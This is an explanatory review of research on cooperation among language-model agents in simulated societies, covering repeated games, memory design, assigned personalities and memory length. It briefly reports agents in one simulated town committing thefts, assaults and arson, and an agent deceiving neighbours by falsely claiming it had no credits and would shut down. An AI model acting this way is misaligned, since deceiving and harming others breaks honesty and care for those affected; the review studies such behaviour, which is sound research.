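# Cooperation and Competition Among Language-Model Agents in Long-Running Societies: The Effects of Personality, Memory and Economic Constraints

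## How these societies are built and how cooperation is measured

A society of language-model agents is a computer simulation in which each agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide what to do. Every agent has some record of its past and usually has points, money, food or energy that it can lose. The agents interact repeatedly over hundreds of rounds or many days, while researchers observe whether they help one another, compete, or cause the whole group to collapse.

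Some researchers use these simulations to test theories about human groups. Others are concerned about how AI systems will behave in practical use. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence World* that companies intend to leave AI systems running for weeks alongside other companies' systems, while most tests last minutes or hours and examine one system at a time. Such tests would miss alliances, bad influence between agents and slow changes in behavior.

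In this field, an *agent* is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. At each turn the model reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. The *underlying model* is the particular language model that makes the decisions, such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's behavior comes from the underlying model together with its memory, its planning routines and the actions open to it. Experimenters therefore change an agent's assigned personality, its memory or its economic circumstances while holding the rest fixed.

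### One step in an agent's life

The simplest loops come from repeated games. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two or three agents played the same game with each other for up to 500 rounds. In each round, a program prompts the model for a move. The published prompt starts with which player the model is, the round number and how many past rounds it can see. The rules and payoffs come next, then a reminder that the other player will see this choice later, that there is a 99% chance of another round, and that the goal is the largest total over the long run. The history follows, with one line per round listing each player's move and the points earned. The prompt ends with an instruction to think briefly and then give the move as a short code.

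The model replies with some sentences of deliberation, called its *reasoning trace*, and a code for its move, such as A0 for "cooperate". The program reads the code, collects the other player's move in the same way, looks up the payoffs and adds a line to the history. Then it writes the prompt for the next round.

In most larger worlds, the prompt also includes a *persona* (the text or numbers that assign the agent a character) and a report of nearby events. In the simulations of *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), an agent learns only of events within its own perceptual range, so two agents in the same town can know quite different things about it. Larger worlds also allow more actions. Emergence World, the simulated town that Akkil and colleagues built, offers more than 120 "tools", which are functions for walking, talking, voting, sending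 credits or throwing a punch. The model picks a tool, and the software determines whether the action succeeds. For example, voting works only in the town hall, so an agent that tries to vote from the library fails, regardless of its reasoning.

The model's parameters stay fixed during a run (one complete simulation from start to finish), and the model retains nothing between calls. An agent "remembers" only the text that the program saved earlier and put back into the prompt. If an agent's *history length* is zero, its prompt includes no past rounds, so even after 400 rounds with the same partner, it has no information about how that partner behaved.

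A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The survey *From Individual to Society* (2024) cites this limit as one reason designers build a separate memory store and fetch items from it as needed. Because memory is ordinary text, an experimenter can shorten it, summarize it or replace it with a history that never happened. Mistakes also persist in memory. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera on large agent populations in the video game Minecraft, describes a villager that answers "a bagel" when asked what it is eating, although it is eating nothing. The answer goes into later prompts, and the agent concludes that it does not need to look for food.

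### From Smallville to persistent societies

The memory design that most later work borrows comes from Smallville, a small simulated town with 25 inhabitants. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, wrote one paragraph about each inhabitant, covering occupation, family and acquaintances, and the program split it into phrases that became the agent's first memories. From then on, everything the agent perceived went into a growing list, the *memory stream*. By the end of a day the list was too long for the prompt, so the program scored each memory on three counts:

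- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 89% after a day and 43% after a week.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone on a date an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation, using numerical representations of the two texts.

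The program rescaled each of these to a 0–1 range and added them with equal weights. Suppose an agent is chatting about its evening plans. Its memory of this morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency but only 0.1 each for importance and relevance, a total of 1.2. Its memory of yesterday's party invitation might score 0.6 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.2, so it enters the prompt first. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

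Smallville's agents also drew conclusions from what they had stored. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program showed the model the agent's last 100 memories and asked what questions those memories could answer. It then retrieved material on each question and had the model write insights based on it. The program added these *reflections* to the memory stream, so an agent could later recall, for example, a judgment about a neighbor without recalling every encounter that led to it.

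In the episode Smallville is known for, Park and colleagues gave one agent, a café owner, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. The invitation spread by word of mouth over two simulated days, and five agents came to the café at the right time. This is a striking demonstration of coordination but weak evidence about cooperation under pressure, because no agent stood to gain by staying away or to lose by coming.

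A year later, *Project Sid* raised the number of agents to between 10 and more than 1,000. Each agent had ten modules running at the same time, for talking, setting goals, judging other agents' feelings and so on. The modules all read from and wrote to one shared record of the agent's state. The longer simulations lasted about four hours.

A society is *persistent* when memories, possessions and relationships carry over from one step to the next, so that an agent's earlier actions still have effects later. Two agents in a repeated game meet this definition minimally, through a shared history and a running score. Emergence World meets it more fully, as its agents keep a log of events, a diary, and a file on each acquaintance with labels for trust or conflict. Their energy and credits run down over time, and agents that run out of energy die. A vote at the town hall can change the rules or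 permanently remove a member. Akkil and colleagues ran Emergence World in runs of 15 days, with ten agents in each world.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, use a stricter definition of a society, which requires agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population in sustained interaction. They say no existing system meets all four criteria. Smallville falls short because its agents shared cooperative goals and were too few. By that standard, the term "society" overstates what much of the research studies, which is often a group of fewer than a dozen agents. Findings from such groups may not carry over to populations of thousands.

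### The standard games

Open-ended towns allow many kinds of behavior, but that behavior is hard to score. To measure cooperation precisely, researchers mostly use *social dilemmas*, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does so.

The best known of these games is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls 3 the reward (R), 1 the punishment (P), 5 the temptation (T) and 0 the sucker's payoff (S). Defecting always earns a player more, 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point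 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, each of three players has one point and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, including those who gave nothing. Each contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5 points. A lone free-rider ends with 2, and if nobody contributes, each player ends with 1.

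In the *trust game*, the players usually move one after the other. The first receives a sum and may pass some of it on. The amount passed is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player passes all of 10 units, the second holds 30, and returning 20 would leave both better off than if the first had passed nothing. But a selfish second player keeps the 30, and a first player who foresees this passes nothing. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that if the players are limited to such all-or-nothing choices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma played in turns. Liu and colleagues simplified the game differently, having both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with unequal payoffs for the two roles.

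They also used the *traveler's dilemma*, in which two players each name a claim from 2 to 5. If the claims are equal, each player gets that amount. If they differ, both players get the lower amount, and then 2 points move from the higher claimant to the lower one. Two players who both claim 5 get 5 each, but if one claims 4 instead, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2.

### When lasting cooperation pays

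In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about points should defect. Repeating the game can change this, because players can punish a defection in later rounds. The harshest such strategy, called *grim trigger*, is to cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever.

Let p be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose that the other player uses grim trigger. A player who always cooperates can expect

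3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, since both sides defect from there on:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 0.5. In general terms the condition is

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When the probability of another round is exactly 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average, and steady cooperation and betrayal both earn 6 points. At 0.99, it lasts 100 rounds on average, and steady cooperation earns 300 points while betrayal earns 104. The sucker's payoff is not in the formula, but it matters to a player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate at all.

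The same formula works for the other games, if a single defection ends cooperation for everyone. Applied to the payoffs that Liu and colleagues chose, it gives these thresholds:

| Game | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | Best payoff for a lone defector | Payoff if all defect | Lowest p for lasting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 | 300 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
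| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (the role with a temptation to defect) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |

The agents' prompts all gave p as 0.99, far above all four thresholds. So when agents in such an experiment stop cooperating, the explanation must include how they read the history or predict their partners' behavior, not just the payoffs.

The calculation holds only if the game has no known last round. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The players also need some memory, but one round is enough. An agent that sees only the previous round can carry out grim trigger by cooperating if both players cooperated in that round and defecting otherwise. Under grim trigger, however, a single defection ends cooperation for good, and because a language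 model's output is partly random, an occasional stray defection is likely over hundreds of rounds. Milder strategies such as *tit for tat*, which copies the other player's last move, allow cooperation to resume.

Grim trigger is one way to prove a much broader result, the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. According to the theorem, if players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold it to. A pattern is stable if no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an opponent can hold a player to 1 point a round, so an average of 3 each can be stable. Permanent defection, at 1 each, is also stable. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but not whether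 a particular group will.

### What counts as cooperation

Cooperation is easy to measure in the games. The *cooperation rate* is the share of decisions in which agents choose the cooperative action, and anyone with the log can recompute it. The rate does not measure motives, so an agent that cooperates out of habit gets the same score as one that has worked out the value of a long partnership.

Outside the games, researchers have to decide what counts as cooperation. They can count gifts. In a *Project Sid* experiment, a chef with limited food stood among four hungry characters, some friendly to the chef and some hostile, and gave the most to those it thought liked it. This could be called generosity or favoritism. Researchers can also count trade and transfers. Akkil and colleagues count the credits that agents voluntarily send each other per day, excluding theft and payments from the system.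 A third measure is group survival, which requires no interpretation, although a group may also survive because food is plentiful.

The last common measure is a label assigned by another language model. *Project Sid* had a model read agents' summaries of one another and rate the feeling in them from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Akkil and colleagues had a model search every logged action for deception, then checked what it flagged against the records. In one typical confirmed case, an agent begged its neighbors for a credit, saying it had none and would shut down, while the ledger showed credits in its account. Counting thefts or punches would have missed this deception. It is harder to judge how far to trust such labels without a ledger to check them against, a problem discussed later with the reliability of the findings.

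A society can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In one of the five worlds in the Emergence World study, all ten agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and all ten were alive after 15 days, but they committed thefts, assaults and arson at a nearly constant rate throughout. These crimes killed nobody directly, because agents in that world die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them. All ten agents also survived in the world run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where none of them committed any of these crimes, so headcount alone would not distinguish the two worlds.

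## Assigned personality and the choice to cooperate

Agents that share one model and one prompt tend to behave alike. Experimenters assign each agent a personality to get a mixed population, or to find out how personality affects cooperation. Most use the *Big Five*, the standard psychological traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and unstable moods). Agreeableness, which covers warmth, trust and concern for others, usually changes cooperation more than the other four traits. This effect is hard to interpret, because calling an agent agreeable comes close to telling it to cooperate.

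### Four ways to assign a personality

The simplest way to assign an agent a personality is to describe it in the prompt. The description can be a short life story, like the paragraphs that define Smallville's inhabitants, or a list of adjectives. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, combined seven pairs of opposite adjectives per trait with nine grades of intensity. Their prompt describes a disagreeable agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", among other things.

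A second option is for the prompt to give a numerical score for each of the five traits, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The experimenter can then change one score while holding the other four fixed, but the model still has to infer what an agreeableness of 1 means in practice.

*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of the desired character, so the character does not have to depend on the prompt.

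*Steering* changes a model's *activations*, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, without changing the prompt or the parameters. Researchers run the model on contrasting prompts, such as agreeable and disagreeable ones, and extract the direction in which the activations differ. During the game, they add this direction to the activations at a layer, replacing h with h + αv, where h is the layer's activations, v is the trait direction and α is the chosen strength. A negative α pushes the model towards the opposite pole of the trait.

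In direct comparisons, prompting is the most effective way to assign a personality. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that a prompt with a few examples produced the intended trait in free text more reliably than steering or fine-tuning. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently override steering. But both studies assessed what models write about themselves or in open text, and a model that sounds agreeable may not cooperate.

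### Steering Mistral-Nemo

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered the personality of Mistral-Nemo, an open 12-billion-parameter model, while it played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better. Each player served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, that player went free and the other served five.

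The opponents were fixed programs that always cooperated, always defected, or chose at random. Ong and colleagues computed four rates from these games. The table gives the median of each rate for the unsteered model and for the model steered towards high agreeableness.

| Measure | What it counts | Opponent | Unsteered | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking | Defecting after the opponent cooperated | Always cooperates | Above 0 | 0.00 |
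| Exploitability | Cooperating although the opponent defects | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness | Cooperating once the opponent returns to cooperation after a defection | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation | Defecting in response to a defection | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Conscientiousness and openness also brought troublemaking down to zero, but no trait moved the other three measures as far as agreeableness did.

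None of these opponents reacts to how the agent treats it, so forgiving a defection cannot make them cooperate more. Against an opponent that defects half the time at random, cooperating brings an average of 3 years in prison a round and defecting 1.5. Because cooperating could only lengthen the agent's sentence, the four rates measure how readily it cooperates but not whether cooperating was wise.

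In a second set of games, players could announce their moves beforehand, using only the words "cooperate" and "defect". The unsteered model's actions contradicted its announcements in a median of 70% of cases. High agreeableness reduced this to zero against an altruistic opponent and 10% against a selfish one. High conscientiousness reduced it to 10% and 20%, respectively.

Finally, Ong and colleagues had steered agents play each other. Two agreeable agents together served 60% fewer years than an unsteered pair. A pair that cooperates in all ten rounds serves 20 years, the minimum, so the unsteered pairs must have served about 50 of a possible 60. The improvement is large partly because the unsteered agents cooperated with each other in at most about a quarter of the rounds. Agreeable and conscientious players consistently did worst when Ong and colleagues counted only a player's own years.

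These results come from one model and one set of payoffs. In preliminary games without steering, the median cooperation rate was 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B, so the choice of model can affect cooperation as much as strongly steering a trait.

### Trait scores in three generations of GPT

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, used numerical scores instead, and tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They first gave each model a standard 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times. All three scored higher than people on agreeableness, at 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5 against a human average of 3.7, and lower on neuroticism, at about 2 against 3.

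The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemma games against five programs, 100 games against each, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Two of the programs, tit for tat and grim trigger, punished defection. Of the other three, one always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random.

In one condition, the prompt included the model's own questionnaire scores, and this alone raised cooperation. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the program that always defected and with the random one, and they earned less as a result. Without the scores, GPT-5 defected in the last round, which is the best choice for a player who knows the number of rounds and cares only about points. With the scores, it almost always cooperated with the three cooperative programs, but its cooperation with the program that always defected hardly changed.

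Sakai and colleagues next set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness again had the strongest effect in every model. At a score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with anyone. Against tit for tat, an agent that defects in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one that always cooperates earns 30, so changing one number in the prompt made the models lose more than half the points they would have earned by always cooperating. Setting agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect because the models already cooperated with most partners. It made them cooperate more with exploitative partners, but this increase shrank from each generation to the next.

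The link also appears in larger groups, but it is weaker. In a simulation of many mobile agents, *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between agreeableness and cooperation.

### Life stories in a game of Split or Steal

A score of 1 or 5 is an extreme and artificial instruction. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used 20 short biographies instead, which are closer to the personas in simulated towns. One describes a nurse with two children who prefers safety to risk, and another a car salesman who is always thinking of his own profit. Four small open models played these characters for 15 rounds each against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, both players said something in Portuguese and then chose at the same time to split or steal. The payoffs were the same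 as in the games of Sakai and colleagues.

Personality mattered much less here. Both players split in about 74% of all rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most games whichever character they played, and only the two Gemma models varied much.

Leon and colleagues sorted the characters into five groups by their main trait. The prosocial group (high agreeableness) and the principled group (high conscientiousness) cooperated most consistently. The analytical group, whose main trait was openness, split least often, even less than the self-interested group. It contained only two characters, a detached rationalist and a gambler, so its result may reflect those two biographies more than openness. The effect of persona is also harder to isolate because the partner had no fixed strategy and Ministral often revealed its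 decision in conversation before the choice.

### Comparison with people

These studies cite human experiments with similar results. Kagel and McGee (2014) found that more agreeable people cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, especially early on. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) reviewed many experiments and also linked agreeableness to cooperation and, according to Sakai and colleagues' summary, to being easier to exploit.

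The match with human behavior is imperfect. Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2011) found that high openness and low neuroticism predicted people's choices, but only when they played for real money. A language model can't spend the points it earns in a simulation, so its games resemble the games that people played for hypothetical money, in which personality predicted nothing. Yet agreeableness affects the models strongly, probably because their training data contains many descriptions of agreeable people. Those descriptions would let the models reproduce the human pattern, and exaggerate it, without the motives that produce it in people.

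### When trait descriptions evolve

Researchers chose the personalities in all these experiments, but Suzuki and Arita (2024) let them evolve in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*. Each of 30 agents had a "gene", a sentence of about ten words describing its character. A program asked the model Llama 2 what a person with that character would do after each possible history of the last two rounds, and used the answers as the agent's strategy. There were 2⁴ = 16 possible histories, because each of the two players had two possible moves in each round.

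Every agent then played 20 rounds against every other agent, with a 5% chance that any move would flip by mistake. Each player scored 4 points for mutual cooperation instead of the usual 3. Agents with higher average scores had more offspring. In 5% of cases, Llama 2 rephrased an offspring's sentence to be either more cooperative or more selfish, chosen at random. Suzuki and Arita ran this process 15 times, for 1,000 generations each time.

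In the run described in detail, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300. The dominant personality sentence in that period was "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely", and agents with it defected after 15 of the 16 histories. Cooperation then jumped to about 55%, dipped, and reached 75% around generation 850 under sentences such as "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." It fell to 15% within 50 generations, after "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" spread.

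A simplified calculation shows how cooperation can start. Suppose 28 of the 30 agents always defect, the other two play tit for tat, starting with cooperation, and no agent makes mistakes. Two defectors earn 1 point each per round. A tit-for-tat agent loses the first round to every defector, so it averages 0.95 points a round against them, but it earns 4 points a round with the other tit-for-tat agent. Over all 29 partners it averages 1.06 points a round, compared with 1.01 for a defector. Chance can easily erase such a small advantage in a population of 30, which fits the long wait before cooperation spread.

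The payoffs also explain the collapse. Among 29 agents that always cooperate, a single defector earns 5 points a round while the others average 3.86, so its offspring spread until few cooperators remain to exploit. Agents with the teamwork sentence did not always cooperate, but they were lenient. They cooperated after 10 of the 16 histories, though their partner had cooperated both times in only 4, so they overlooked at least some recent defections. Certain words were associated with being exploited. For example, agents whose sentence contained "good" cooperated while their partner defected in about 40% of rounds. Some of the most successful exploiters had sentences that put personal growth first and then mentioned "genuinely caring" for others' feelings.

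The cooperation rate averaged 0.31 over all runs, compared with 0.50 in a model without language, where mutations flipped single moves in the strategy. Rewording a sentence can change many of the 16 responses at once or none of them, and Suzuki and Arita think this is why their populations stayed stuck for long periods and then changed abruptly. The numbers depend on how one older model responds to short sentences. *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a related model that adds psychological measurements of the changing traits.

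### Whether an assigned character lasts

Ten or fifteen rounds are few compared with the weeks that a persistent society may simulate. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested personas over 102 trading days. Each day a model read a share price, company news and the result of its last trade, then chose to buy, hold or sell. The prompt assigned the model one of three personas drawn from research on investors: overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following. It repeated the persona every day, so the description was always in the model's context.

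Personas written as plain descriptions changed the agents' trading decisions, with a significant difference from the no-persona condition in all 24 comparisons. But the resulting behavior was often too rigid or too erratic to resemble a coherent character. Playing an overconfident investor, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla shares on all 102 days in all five runs, whatever the news. With the same persona, GPT-5.4-mini varied its trades so much that its final returns on Tesla had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. The loss-averse persona did not reliably make agents hold on after a loss, which was the habit Wang and colleagues tested for.

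Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,202 examples of persona-based decisions, and its loss-averse investor then chose to hold almost every day. THEATRON has no partners or cooperation, so it bears on social dilemmas only indirectly. Still, an agent that turns "agreeable" into "always cooperate" would fail in the same way as Gemini's overconfident investor, and a ten-round game against a friendly partner would not reveal that failure.

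Fine-tuning also worked less well than prompting in a test of conversation. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, trained two small models on forum posts and dialogues labeled with Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme of 16 personalities that psychologists often criticize. Three other language models then read new dialogues and guessed which type each speaker was playing. They guessed better when the speakers ran on the original models with only a prompt. When distinguishing introverts from extraverts, for instance, their accuracy was 60% with the original Ministral model and about 45% with its two tuned versions. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the judges often disagreed with one another and forum posts are poor training for a work meeting. But it does suggest that training on personality data is not an easy way to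 stabilize a persona.

### Is an agreeable agent only following orders?

If a prompt describes an agent as "very uncooperative, very selfish" and the agent defects, it has followed its instructions. On this view, the experiments measure how well agents follow instructions, and agreeableness predicts cooperation only because being agreeable partly means being cooperative.

There is good evidence for this view. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) assigned GPT agents a concern for fairness or a selfish character, without using any personality theory. Over five rounds, two fair agents cooperated nearly 100% of the time and two selfish agents less than 10%, a difference as large as any that agreeableness has produced. The finding that GPT-4o cooperates more when told its own questionnaire scores also supports this view. If those scores described a disposition that already guided its play,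 repeating them should have changed little. Steering keeps the trait words out of the game prompt but does not avoid the problem, because the trait direction comes from contrasting prompts about the trait and can carry the same association.

Sakai and colleagues reply that a model that merely matched words would cooperate with everybody, whereas their models adjusted to the opponent. This is fair for GPT-5 with its own fairly high agreeableness score, which cooperated with reciprocating partners and held back from the constant defector. The reply fails for the lowest agreeableness setting, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected against every opponent, as they would if they were simply obeying the persona. The adjustment could also come from the model's general skill at the game, with the persona only making it more or less cooperative overall.

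Keluskar and colleagues offer a stronger reply, having tried to separate the effect of an assigned trait from that of a direct order. In their bargaining task, a buyer and a seller made offers until one accepted or the talks ended. Disagreeable prompts cut the share of GPT-4o's negotiations that ended in a deal from 37% to 1%. To see whether this was simple refusal, they explicitly ordered other agents to keep proposing but never accept. That order did not reproduce the pattern. The disagreeable agents rarely closed a deal, but they kept making counteroffers and moving from their opening price at nearly the normal rate, in ways that differed between models.

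They also rewrote the disagreeable prompt in neutral words. The harsh adjectives had inflated the effect, and how much of it remained with the neutral wording depended on the model. The effect also depended on the task. Disagreeable teams argued far more in every setting where agents talked freely, yet three of four models completed about as many steps of a programming project as before. In open-ended research planning, GPT-4o's completed steps fell from 10.5 to 3.5, while Claude Sonnet 4's did not fall.

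Researchers have also tested whether a persona affects behavior that its wording does not name. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable and found a large shift in their questionnaire answers but almost none in sycophancy, the tendency to give up one's own answer to match someone else's opinion. By contrast, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy. The two studies used different tests, moral dilemmas in one and a large set of opinion questions in the other, and their disagreement has not been resolved.

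The circularity objection therefore explains much of what happens at the extremes, especially the total defection at an agreeableness of 1. It explains less well why conscientiousness, a trait about discipline and duty, reduced lying in Mistral-Nemo, or why the same disagreeable prompt ruins teamwork in one model but not in another. Researchers can raise or lower cooperation by adjusting agreeableness, but these results do not show that the models have personalities that produce cooperation.

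### Why agreeable agents can be exploited

An agent can cooperate safely only if it stops cooperating with partners who defect. Steering Mistral-Nemo towards agreeableness weakened this response, lowering its retaliation rate from 1.00 to 0.25. Against a constant defector, the steered model cooperated in about 44% of rounds. It received five years instead of three in each of those rounds, which added roughly 9 years to its total over the game and took about 13 off the defector's. A partner that notices this has every reason to keep defecting.

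Many agents already have some of this weakness before they are given an agreeable persona. Han and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that the trained versions scored about half a standard deviation higher on self-reported agreeableness.

An agent can be agreeable without being easy to exploit. Telling GPT-5 its scores, for example, raised its cooperation mainly with partners who cooperated in return. How much an agent is exploited also depends on its partner. In the Split or Steal games, the prosocial characters were among those exploited least, and the analytical and self-interested ones were exploited slightly more, probably because GPT-4.1 mini mostly answered cooperation with cooperation. People seem to respond similarly. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), human players cooperated most, and kept their word most often, with an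 agent that had an agreeable persona.

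## How much of the past an agent can see

Agents need some memory to sustain cooperation, though seeing one past round can be enough. Researchers disagree about whether more memory helps further, as theorists did before anyone tested the question at length on language models. In the largest such test, Liu and colleagues found that showing agents long histories usually reduces cooperation.

### Theory and human experiments

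Longer memory can support cooperation by making punishment more effective. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, modeled populations in which players copy the strategies that earn more. They compared how many cooperative strategies and how many defecting strategies could resist every possible invader. Longer memory shifted the balance towards cooperation because it helps cooperators punish occasional defectors more effectively. It helps defectors much less, since they can punish a rare cooperator only by defecting, which they would do anyway.

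The benefit of memory shrinks as more players share one game. Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of ten players whose memory started at one round and could evolve. In two-player games, memory grew and cooperators took over. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, identified a family of strategies that use long memory well, which they call *all-or-none*. An all-or-none player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, all players made the same choice. If one player defects alone, everyone defects for k rounds and then returns to cooperation. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. A player who defects saves c once, then loses b − c in each of the k rounds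 of punishment. Defecting does not pay if

k(b − c) ≥ c, or b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

With one round of memory, the benefit must be at least twice the cost, while with two rounds 1.5 times is enough. But players need to remember when each move happened. When Hilbe and colleagues let players remember only how often each side had cooperated, longer memory did little to raise cooperation. *Conditional Cooperation with Longer Memory* (Glynatsi et al., 2024) also found that longer memory tends to promote cooperation, especially when players use the exact sequence of moves.

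However, longer memory can also harm cooperation. Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated agents on a network who played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors and learned from them how others had behaved. Cooperation did not emerge when memory was too short. Memory of around 5–10 periods could produce largely cooperative societies, but longer memory was harmful.

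Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, found a similar peak in people. They put 368 students into groups of eight for 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round paired every student with a random, anonymous member of the group, and the screen showed what the two had done in their last L meetings, with L between 0 and 4. Because the students could not recognize one another, the screen was their only useful record of a partner's past choices. Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10%. It peaked at about 60% when the screen showed two meetings, significantly higher than with four.

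Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of unbroken cooperation made students less likely to betray a partner, but past defections lowered their cooperation more than past cooperation raised it. In the model that they fitted to the data, one conditional cooperator cooperates with another with probability

(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.30^L),

where n is the number of remembered meetings in which the partner cooperated. If the partner always cooperated, this gives 91% for two meetings and 99% for four. If the partner cooperated only half the time, it gives 80% for two and 76% for four. The formula describes the results neatly, but Ma and colleagues chose its two constants to fit the same few cooperation rates that it explains. Their longest memory was also only four meetings, so the experiment cannot show what dozens would do.

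The two sides partly address different questions. In the evolutionary models that favor long memory, selection keeps the strategies that use a long record well and removes the rest. The students did not go through this selection, and neither does a language model that receives 80 lines of history in its prompt.

### The memory curse

Most earlier experiments with language models lasted ten rounds or fewer, which is too short to test this. According to Liu and colleagues, one of them, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), found that models can cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but often do not forgive a defection.

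Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in the four games described earlier, with history lengths of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. They repeated every combination three times, for up to 500 rounds each time. All agents in a game used the same underlying model, though their memories differed in one later test. The models were much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026.

When agents could see no history, cooperation was usually low. In the public goods and trust games, it stayed below 15% for every model except Mistral-7B, which contributed 65.6% of the time in the public goods game. Defecting makes sense here, because a partner with no memory can't respond to it later. In the prisoner's dilemma, seeing one past round was enough for all seven models to cooperate at least 99% of the time.

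Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call the *memory curse*. The table gives cooperation rates in percent for some of these 18 combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
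| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
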